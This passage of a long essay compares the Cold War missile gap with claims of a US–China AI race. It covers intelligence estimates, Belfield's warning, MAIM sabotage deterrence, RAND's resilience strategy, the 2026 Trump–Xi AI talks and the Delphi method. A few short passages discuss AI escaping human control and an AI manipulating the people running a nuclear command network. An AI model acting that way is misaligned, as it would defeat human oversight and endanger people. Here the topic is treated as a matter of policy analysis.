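The documents point to September 1961 as the date of the discovery of only four Soviet missiles, though some accounts place it in June. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the NIE of 7 June, still gave a joint figure of 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September, the agencies reported a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then, analysts had found two missile complexes in satellite photographs from June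 and July, which may explain the earlier date.

The figure of four comes from the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme, not from either estimate. The CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter used that analysis in a study that Bird and Bird also reprint. Thielmann's count for the end of 1960 is lower, at two.

### From "could" to "would"

In 1957 the agencies estimated what the Soviet Union was able to build. Their figure of 500 missiles was what they meant by a "substantial" force, a term they acknowledged in the same CIA document that they had "arbitrarily defined." The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Comparing 500 with 65 therefore meant comparing the most the Soviet Union could build with what the United States intended to build.

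In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Defense Secretary, told Congress that the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build, rather than what it could build. This was a better question, but the change looked like a trick because Gates's predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing in January 1960 by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, answered that the agencies had learned more about Soviet decisions on weapons programs.

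The agencies still knew very little. In their February 1960 estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), they based their view of Soviet aims partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American forces. In June 1961 they repeated the exercise and calculated that about 50 launchers would be enough to hit the 25 main American metropolitan areas, and that about 100 would give the Soviet Union a moderate assurance of severely damaging SAC's air bases. "We have had to use US criteria", they wrote, meaning American ideas of which targets were worth attacking and how much damage was enough. They acknowledged that such calculations were no firm basis for estimating Soviet goals, but still concluded that the Soviet Union was building towards several hundred launchers.

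The production figures were also speculative. The agencies had never located the factory making the missiles. They assumed one large plant reaching a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month by about mid-1960, which would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After subtracting those needed for tests and space launches, they estimated 125 to 200 for the operational force. Each step was reasonable, but the agencies could not tell from the calculation whether Soviet leaders wanted the missiles. In September they concluded that those leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and cumbersome, and wait for a better model.

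Estimates of what an opponent could do are still useful. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief objected that the joint estimate no longer included one. He thought the Soviet Union could have at most 200 launchers, and considered that figure "just as important" as the probable one. The department also said that 200 launchers were definitely less likely than 100, a kind of qualification that politicians quoting the earlier figures had rarely heard. CIA analysts that year put the highest level they could reconcile with the evidence at 100 to 150, and thought a strict reading could support fewer than 50. All these limits were far too high, but the State Department was right to want both a maximum and a probable figure, because a government needs to know what it can't rule out.

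### Looking for missiles that were not there

The CIA's U-2 aircraft had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months during the missile gap controversy to avoid provoking the Soviets. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, a suspected missile base. According to Parkinson and Potter, a successful flight would have identified launch facilities there.

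Without photographs, analysts could still count Soviet missile tests by radar. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, told Dulles that the CIA had counted only six tests and must be missing many more. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six were too few to fit the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles within a year or two. An interagency committee looked for more tests and found none. The CIA took several more months to conclude that the forecast itself was wrong.

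The slow pace of testing eventually changed the estimates. Late in 1958 a panel of outside engineers and officers expected 20 to 30 further tests by the following July. When they met again in August 1959 there had been only 15, and they decided the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort.

The search for bases was harder to settle. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites. In the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an analyst recalls that a joint group reviewed the evidence and reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. In August the agencies still could not positively identify another. But in that month's National Intelligence Estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, their projections ranged from 200 to 700 launchers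 by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief protested that setting aside the negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

How much a failed search proves depends on how thorough it was. Suppose the Soviet Union had 12 missile complexes, about the number the agencies assumed in June 1961, and American intelligence had a 5 per cent chance of confirming each one. It would confirm none about 54 per cent of the time, so an empty search would prove very little. If the chance was 20 per cent for each complex, it would confirm none only about 7 per cent of the time. The Army and Navy argued that the chance must be fairly high, because the missile was about twice the size of an Atlas and needed railway lines and large fuelling facilities, which would have made a big construction programme hard to hide.

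The Air Force argued in June 1961 that nobody could expect to identify "more than a small portion" of the Soviet programme. It added that if some suspected sites proved false, others would undoubtedly turn up to replace them. Almost no failed search could weaken this belief. According to Kaplan, SAC's own intelligence officers went further and claimed in briefings that missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

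Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, covered enough of the Soviet Union that failing to find missiles became evidence that they were not there. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, returned more usable coverage of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax.

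### Boasts, budgets and an election

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the "mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Naftali thought Khrushchev was hiding Soviet weakness because he feared the United States would exploit it and because he wanted to spend more on consumer goods.

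Each armed service's estimate also supported its case for funding, since the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money. This rivalry is good reason to distrust the Air Force's figures, but it also led people to dismiss the lowest figures, which were the most accurate. Kaplan dates the Army and Navy's sharp break with the others to February 1960, but it came in August. In the February NIE, they still accepted the joint range of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, though they favoured the lower end.

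The Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 launchers in mid-1961, the Air Force expected about 200, and the CIA's estimate fell in between. The CIA's figure looked like a neutral compromise because the services disagreed and the CIA had no missiles to buy, but it was still many times too high. All the estimates shared this error, so allowing for self-interest on both sides would not have corrected it.

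Eisenhower had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also sat on RAND's board, to study warning of an attack and the protection of civilians. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (November 1957), known as the Gaither report, used the intelligence estimates to put a date on the danger. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The specific date and the call to act at once made the uncertainty in "might" matter less. The report was secret, but the press was soon discussing its conclusions.

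Eisenhower doubted the missile gap partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap. He could not explain his doubts to Congress without revealing the U-2 flights. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, was hearing the Air Force's figures, some of them through his former assistant, Lanphier. The Democrats made the gap a theme of the 1960 election. Their candidate, John F. Kennedy, said on television that October that the Russians "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles. His claim was threat inflation, because the intelligence agencies were still arguing about whether the Russians would be ahead. As president, he joked about his part in spreading the myth, on a recording played at the JFK Library.

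### What a prudent analyst could have concluded in 1958

An analyst in early 1958 knew that the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the United States had one in service, and had exploded an atomic bomb years earlier than the American military had expected. The Soviet Union also had plenty of factories, and almost nobody outside the country could see what they were making. The analyst could not reasonably have ruled out 100 Soviet missiles in 1960. Naftali similarly argues that, without good intelligence, presidents could hardly gamble that Khrushchev was bluffing, especially while he was threatening Western access to Berlin.

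But the evidence was only good enough to support a wide range of estimates, from a handful of Soviet missiles to a hundred or more, and to suggest what to watch, such as the rate of testing. It was not enough to predict a date by which SAC would be helpless. By late 1959, Soviet tests were well behind the expected pace, so analysts should have been quickly lowering the upper end of the range.

Kennedy said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security". Whether this is good advice depends on the precaution. Protecting the bombers was fairly cheap and made sense whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred. Approving the Corona satellites, as Eisenhower did in February 1958, was even better because it reduced the uncertainty. Buying hundreds of extra missiles to match a possible Soviet force was much harder to justify, since they would take years to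 build and could give the Soviet Union a reason to build more.

### What RAND's analysts could see

RAND did not invent the missile gap. Albert Wohlstetter's argument was about how many bombers would survive an attack, so it did not depend on a Soviet lead. People at RAND preferred the term "deterrence gap".

The argument still depended on the Soviet Union having enough missiles to destroy SAC on the ground. The agencies estimated that even a moderate assurance of severe damage in 1961 would require about 100 launchers. With four launchers, the Soviet Union could not have attacked SAC's 55 American bases with missiles. Kaplan is therefore right that Wohlstetter relied on the same estimates as the people who talked about a missile gap, though Wohlstetter's argument was better. His warning about missiles was early but not baseless. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers by mid-1963, though by then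 SAC was spreading its bombers out and new American missiles were entering service in protected silos and submarines.

RAND's analysts were unlikely to discover the error. According to Kaplan, the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, including RAND, after 1958, just before the estimates began to fall and the Army and Navy began to dissent. After that, RAND got its figures from the Air Force and sometimes from SAC, whose estimates were even higher.

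This weakened one of RAND's best safeguards, sensitivity analysis, in which analysts changed an assumption to see whether the conclusion still held. Having read that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs, they tested attacks with 150 or 250 and thought this left a generous margin for error. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. A sensitivity test protects against error only within the range the analyst tries, and here the range was based on a single client's estimate. Still, the analysts did not need a clearance to test an attack with 20 missiles.

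Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, learned the truth while working in the Pentagon in 1961. More than fifty years later, he told The Real News that someone there had broken security rules in late September by telling him the new figure, four missiles. Only a handful of people at RAND were cleared to see the satellite evidence, and he was not one of them. He said he could not tell his RAND colleagues, because they would all have lost their access if he had.

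His memory of the exact numbers is unreliable. He recalled that in 1961 the CIA had estimated about 120 Soviet ICBMs and the State Department about 160, but their probable figures in the June NIE were 50 to 100 and 75 to 125, respectively. The September NIE gave 10 to 25 launchers, so "four" may have been an informal figure he heard that month, or a later count he misremembered as coming from that time. Other evidence supports the general point about clearances. Arthur Raymond, a RAND vice-president, sat on the panel that reviewed the new satellite evidence that September and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads.

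Secrecy cannot fully explain why RAND's staff went on believing in the gap. Ellsberg also remembered hearing that the Army and Navy estimated only "a few" missiles, and that Air Force colleagues thought this nearly treasonous. If he remembered correctly, some people at RAND could have known of the low figure and dismissed it because of who had produced it. The new figure also leaked on 25 September, four days after the NIE, when the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in *The Washington Post* that the maximum estimate had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50. But readers at RAND could not see the photographs behind the new estimate. In a passage from his memoir that The Real News quotes, Ellsberg wrote that the figure was incredible to anyone who did not know that such intelligence existed.

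### Why the plans barely changed

Ellsberg thought the discovery should have led to a complete reconsideration, because a country bent on a first strike would have built more missiles. He cited Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence specialist who wrote the report of an interagency group studying the new estimates. By Ellsberg's second-hand account, the group asked whether planned American forces were adequate and concluded that they were, but nobody asked whether they were excessive. A review limited to the first question could not produce a reason to cut forces, even if the enemy's force turned out to be smaller than expected.

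The agencies attributed the low number of launchers to the Soviet switch to a better missile, and still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Their explanation was largely correct. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Planners buying missiles for the middle of the decade had some reason to plan for more than the four launchers of 1961.

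The September NIE estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Ellsberg's remark that the Soviets had "essentially nothing" was true only of missiles that could reach the United States. The new evidence undermined the fear of a surprise attack on SAC, but it was much less reassuring to America's allies.

Domestic politics also protected the plans. Ellsberg says that Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, thought he could justify no more than about 400 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM, but feared impeachment if he bought fewer than 1,000. Some in the Air Force wanted 10,000. McNamara settled on 1,000. The correction may have helped him resist the largest demands, but it did not bring the programme down to the size he thought the country needed.

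Ellsberg believed that the United States could probably have kept Soviet forces very small by agreeing to limit its own. This is plausible because Khrushchev wanted to cut military spending, but it is far from certain, since the Soviets built up their forces later in the decade and American analysts underestimated the build-up. The review Garthoff described could not have tested the idea, because the group was asked only whether American forces were large enough.

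## Claims that the United States is in an AI race with China

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used Ellsberg's account of the missile gap to warn about AI. He feared that people who worry about AI would one day support a dangerous race with a rival that was not competing.

### Belfield's argument

Belfield begins with two groups of well-meaning experts. Physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they thought Germany was building one, but in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. In the late 1950s, RAND analysts and others supported a rapid build-up of ICBMs because they expected hundreds of Soviet missiles, although Soviet leaders had chosen in 1958 to wait. In Belfield's view, both groups mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

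Belfield then asks whether AI experts could make the same mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They might believe that a rival, most likely China, had a better than one in ten chance of building it first, and then back a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, and Belfield put the modern equivalent at about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not rushing to build AGI, the United States would have hurried towards it before anyone knew how to make it safe.

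Belfield draws three lessons from this. Experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own, and they can look for evidence in computing power, government spending and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. They should be wary of secrecy, because it sustained both mistaken beliefs. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he had left. Finally, scientists should not give up their bargaining power easily, since governments can't run such programmes without them.

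### Weak points in the historical cases

Belfield suggests that the sprints brought forward the bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. The ICBM figure is doubtful, because the Air force was developing the Atlas ICBM years before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States did. The missile gap better explains how many missiles the United States bought than when it invented them. But McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the gap had disappeared, which suggests that learning the truth about a rival is not enough to stop a programme. Similarly, Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had access to much the same information about Germany as he did, and hardly any of them left.

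The estimate for the atomic bomb is also uncertain, and it cannot be tested. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and Britain had begun work on a bomb before the Manhattan Project started. Belfield can reply that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only by spying on the American project, so a slower American programme would have meant a slower Soviet one.

A bigger problem is that Belfield chose cases in which the fear was mistaken. These prove that experts can imagine a race that isn't happening, but not how often they do. He acknowledges errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need much longer to build an atomic bomb. In one of his own examples, the Soviet Union assumed in the 1970s that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield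 counts this as a Soviet mistake, because President Nixon had ended the American programme. But an American who assumed that the Soviet Union had stopped too would also have been wrong.

How confident an expert should be before supporting a sprint depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is sprinting, *B* the benefit of sprinting if it is, and *C* the harm of sprinting if it isn't. A sprint is worthwhile only if:

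*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. It drops to 20 per cent if falling behind a rival that is really sprinting would be four times as bad as a needless sprint, and rises to 80 per cent if the needless sprint would be four times as bad. Belfield's demand for high confidence therefore assumes that a needless sprint would do great harm. That is plausible if hurried developers could lose control of an AI system, but someone who mainly fears Chinese domination will set the threshold much lower. People with either fear should want better information about the rival, which costs far less than a sprint.

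### Similar models and similar spending

People who say that the United States and China are in an AI race may mean that the two countries' models are about equally good, that they spend similar amounts on AI, that the Chinese state is running a programme to build AGI, or that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

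There is good evidence that China can follow closely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. This shows that a lead can shrink to months, though not that it always will, and a single release from early 2025 is a poor guide to the size of the gap in late 2026. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement between those who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and those who think catching up will become slower and more expensive.

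Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country's strength in AI will depend on both how capable its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. So even if American and Chinese models scored equally on tests, one country could still be more powerful. If both had the same model but one had five times the chips, it could run five times as many copies. Taiwan is central to the production of advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the American government tightened those restrictions just before the two presidents met in November 2026. This shows that Washington cares a lot about chips, but it doesn't show how far the restrictions have set China back.

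Spending is weaker evidence of a race between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, and that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". These companies compete with one another for customers and would probably spend heavily even if China had no AI industry, so their spending need not be a sign of the government sprint that Belfield worried about. Export controls also distort comparisons of spending between the two countries, because a company that can't buy the best chips gets less computing power for the same money.

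### Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Both plans are ambitious, but neither announces a crash programme to build AGI. A government could, however, keep such a programme secret.

American analysts have had to imagine what a Chinese AGI programme would look like. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Sytsma explains, players advising the American president receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Rehearsing a crisis is sensible, but the game begins with the evidence that a real adviser would most need to question. Players could easily learn more about how to respond to a race than about how to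 check whether there is one.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, made the best-known public proposal for a state programme when it recommended a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. A Chinese analyst looking for evidence that the United States is racing to build advanced AI could cite that recommendation, just as American analysts once cited Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

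A secret programme on the scale RAND imagined would need a great many chips, a large power supply and many of China's best researchers. If American intelligence looked hard for these and found nothing, that would be real evidence against such a programme, just as the failure to find missile bases eventually became real evidence in 1961. It would be much weaker evidence against quiet Chinese government support for private companies, whose datacentres would look like ordinary commercial ones.

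### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The urgency of the race depends most on whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, contains conflicting views on how dangerous the competition is.

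In that collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this kind of deterrence, an attacker with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the attack under real conditions. If the opponent has 300 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5 per cent. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile defence could instead smuggle small nuclear devices across the border.

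However, the warheads might not be independent, because an AI system that took over the opponent's command network could disable many of them at once. Fearon answers that a country can disconnect the network from outside systems, but he says he isn't sure what it could do against an AI that manipulated the people running it.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* raises another objection, that nuclear deterrence has survived because defeating it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If an attacker can build another missile for $1 million and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the defender loses the contest. A country with much better AI might reverse that ratio by making interceptors very cheaply. This is a serious argument about a long-lasting lead, but a six-month lead wouldn't help, because the country would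 still have to build the factories and the interceptors while its rival looked for other ways to deliver a bomb.

RAND's Brian Jackson questions whether the AI race has a finish line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) separates five races, including military use, adoption across the economy and the management of AI risks. Jackson argues that the first country to reach advanced AI would begin to collect benefits over time, minus the harm from accidents and misuse. As an invented example, suppose the leader starts two years early and gains 100 a year but loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful follower gains the same but loses only 10. The leader is 120 ahead when the follower starts, but the follower closes the gap by 30 a year and catches up after four years. The follower can catch up only if the leader can't use its lead to stop it, so Jackson's argument needs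 something like Fearon's to support it.

### The case for urgency

The strongest reason for urgency is that AI might do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they compare a country that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

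If they are right, Belfield's test could be falsely reassuring, because an analyst might correctly find no Chinese Manhattan Project and still miss a private Chinese company that was close to automating its research. But the same authors think that losing control would be highly likely if people ran this process at full speed. Their scenario therefore makes both sprinting and falling behind more dangerous.

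Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to go faster in her essay. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither country knows how far the other has progressed, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in effect that haste itself is the danger, because companies in fierce competition neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument relies heavily on transparency, and the missile gap is a discouraging example because both Khrushchev and Eisenhower had reasons to hide what they knew.

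### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the Cold War as a model for managing the competition. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect China would act before it succeeded.

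*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state warns the others that it will sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance. A state would begin with spying, then secretly interfere with training, then openly attack datacentres or their power supply with cyberweapons. Missile strikes would be the last step before wider hostilities. The paper argues that states are already close to this situation, because large datacentres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

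The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM threatens to attack before a rival finishes its project. It therefore has to know how close the rival is to finishing. American intelligence could not tell how far the Soviet missile programme had got until it had satellite photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a datacentre without revealing its secrets. Their proposal looks much safer with such inspections.

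Hendrycks and colleagues also reverse RAND's advice to protect the bombers. They want states to agree not to fortify their datacentres, so that sabotage remains possible. This gives each side a reason to act early, but a cyberattack on a remote datacentre might kill nobody, so acting early would be much less terrible than a nuclear first strike. A harder problem is that Hendrycks and colleagues want every act of sabotage to be impossible to misread, yet they also recommend cyberattacks that look like ordinary training failures. A government whose training run had failed for ordinary reasons might conclude that it was under attack.

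### RAND's alternative

RAND researchers have looked for alternatives to these threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces. They say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

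Their approach is close to RAND's advice of 1956. Protecting datacentres and power supplies, like protecting the bombers, makes sense whether or not the rival is sprinting. It would also help against criminals and accidents. Mueller had written in the 2025 collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a state might attack out of fear of an advantage its rival could never obtain. A country has less reason to attack if it is confident that it would survive its rival's success.

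An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), credits the paper with rejecting preventive attacks but raises several objections. One is that if AI can rapidly improve itself, a country that gets through the transition may only postpone defeat. The review also reports that the paper expresses doubt that states could tell when a rival was near AGI, yet proposes a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. Spotting a new weapon may be easier than judging how close a rival is to AGI, but both depend on good intelligence.

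The reviewer's best objection is that Chinese leaders might take American defences for preparations to dominate. The Soviet interviews give some reason for hope. Soviet officers had taken America's poorly protected missile silos as a sign that it planned to strike first, so visible protection might have reassured them. But China would have more cause for suspicion than the Soviets did, because developers can keep training a more powerful model in a protected datacentre, whereas a bomber in a shelter sits idle.

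### What a review of nuclear comparisons found

These strategies belong to a larger body of work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works. She searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, screened them by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up their references. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

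Works comparing AI with nuclear weapons cover four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz found that the comparison often misleads people who try to copy nuclear policies directly. Inspectors can detect nuclear material, but software is easy to copy and hard to monitor. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear weapons from early on. There is also less agreement about AI's dangers than there was about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. Scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a description of the whole AI competition because AI has uses throughout the economy, but they accept that one is possible in military AI. Chips, like uranium, are a scarce input that governments can control, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,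 can use the model without having trained it.

Her main conclusion is that the comparison is valuable anyway, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about policies that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but her selection favoured that conclusion, since the 43 works could not include any that dismissed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or that drew no recommendations from it. And if both similarities and differences count as useful, it is hard to say what would make a comparison bad. Belfield's argument requires very little similarity because it concerns how experts misjudge a rival, while MAIM requires much more because it works only if governments can detect and stop an AI project in time.

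Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and safety spending can increase risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. If this is right, a small gap between American and Chinese AI systems is a reason to be cautious as well as a reason to hurry.

### The talks of autumn 2026

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares the competition to the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game of this kind to include risks that both countries share, such as AI that escapes human control, and finds that these risks could create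 conditions for cooperation.

An invented example shows how. The table gives the result for the United States, and the game is the same for China. In the lower two rows, each country that races lowers both countries' results by 3 points because racing adds to the risk of disaster.

| American choice | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no shared risk | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no shared risk | 5 | 1 |
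| Hold back, shared risk | 3 | −3 |
| Race, shared risk | 2 | −5 |

A country is always better off racing if the risk isn't shared, and always better off holding back if it is, even if the other country races. Real leaders don't know these payoffs, so persuading them that the risk is large and shared could matter more than any promise they make.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. In statements that followed, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again no later than November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News'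 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to BigGo Finance, agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

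The talks are compatible with a race, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for years while building weapons. The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far. If an AI system trained in one country damaged networks in the other, officials could ask whether it was an accident before they treated it as an attack. But the September statements promise an exchange of views, not inspections or figures for each other's largest AI projects. Officials in either country who suspect the other of a sprint will still have to rely mainly on intelligence.

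## How expert opinions were turned into numbers

In 1951, nobody at RAND could calculate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American industry, so Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate the number. They then told the experts some of what the others thought and asked again. This procedure became known as the Delphi method. Researchers now use similar methods to produce numerical estimates of AI dangers that nobody has yet observed.

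### Seven experts and an imaginary bombing campaign

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that they wanted the "most reliable opinion consensus" a group of experts could give. They asked the experts to choose targets in American industry as a Soviet planner would, and to estimate how many 20-kiloton bombs, each about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, would cut US munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

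The experts answered five questionnaires over several weeks instead of debating the question in a meeting, where a senior or forceful colleague might have swayed the others. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on information and arguments without revealing whose they were. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

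Dalkey and Helmer presented this as an experiment in method and conceded that they had led the experts to some extent by choosing which information to send back. A larger problem was that the question concerned munitions output, which matters in a war long enough for factories to replace what the armies use up, as in 1939–45, but much less in one that might be decided in days. The seven experts could have agreed perfectly on the number of bombs without noticing this. By 1956 RAND's bomber analysts were counting destroyed cities instead of industrial targets, and were assuming Soviet bombs fifty times as powerful. The Delphi report stayed secret for about ten years, according to heise online, so few outsiders could have raised the problem while it still mattered.

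### Agreement and accuracy

If the true number had been 1,000 bombs, the range of the first answers would have included it, but the range of the final answers would not. Feedback had reduced the scatter in the answers, which is the variance in the formula that Hägele and colleagues applied to AI models. It would have reduced the bias only if the experts who changed their minds were moving towards the right answer.

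RAND later tested Delphi on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, and Dalkey reported in *Delphi* that the group's median usually moved towards the truth. This makes sense, since an expert who has forgotten some factor may reconsider after seeing that everyone else's figure is ten times higher. But Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the narrowing in the range of answers came between the first two rounds, as soon as people had seen a summary of the other answers. Some of them were probably changing their answers to match the group rather than because of the evidence.

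The rules of the method encouraged this. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires, in which only people whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to justify or reconsider them. If the intelligence agencies had used this method to settle the missile gap in June 1961, the Army and Navy would have had to justify their estimate of "a few" Soviet launchers, which was the best estimate any agency offered. The other agencies would have received that justification without a service's name attached, though.

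Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of *n* experts is then:

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

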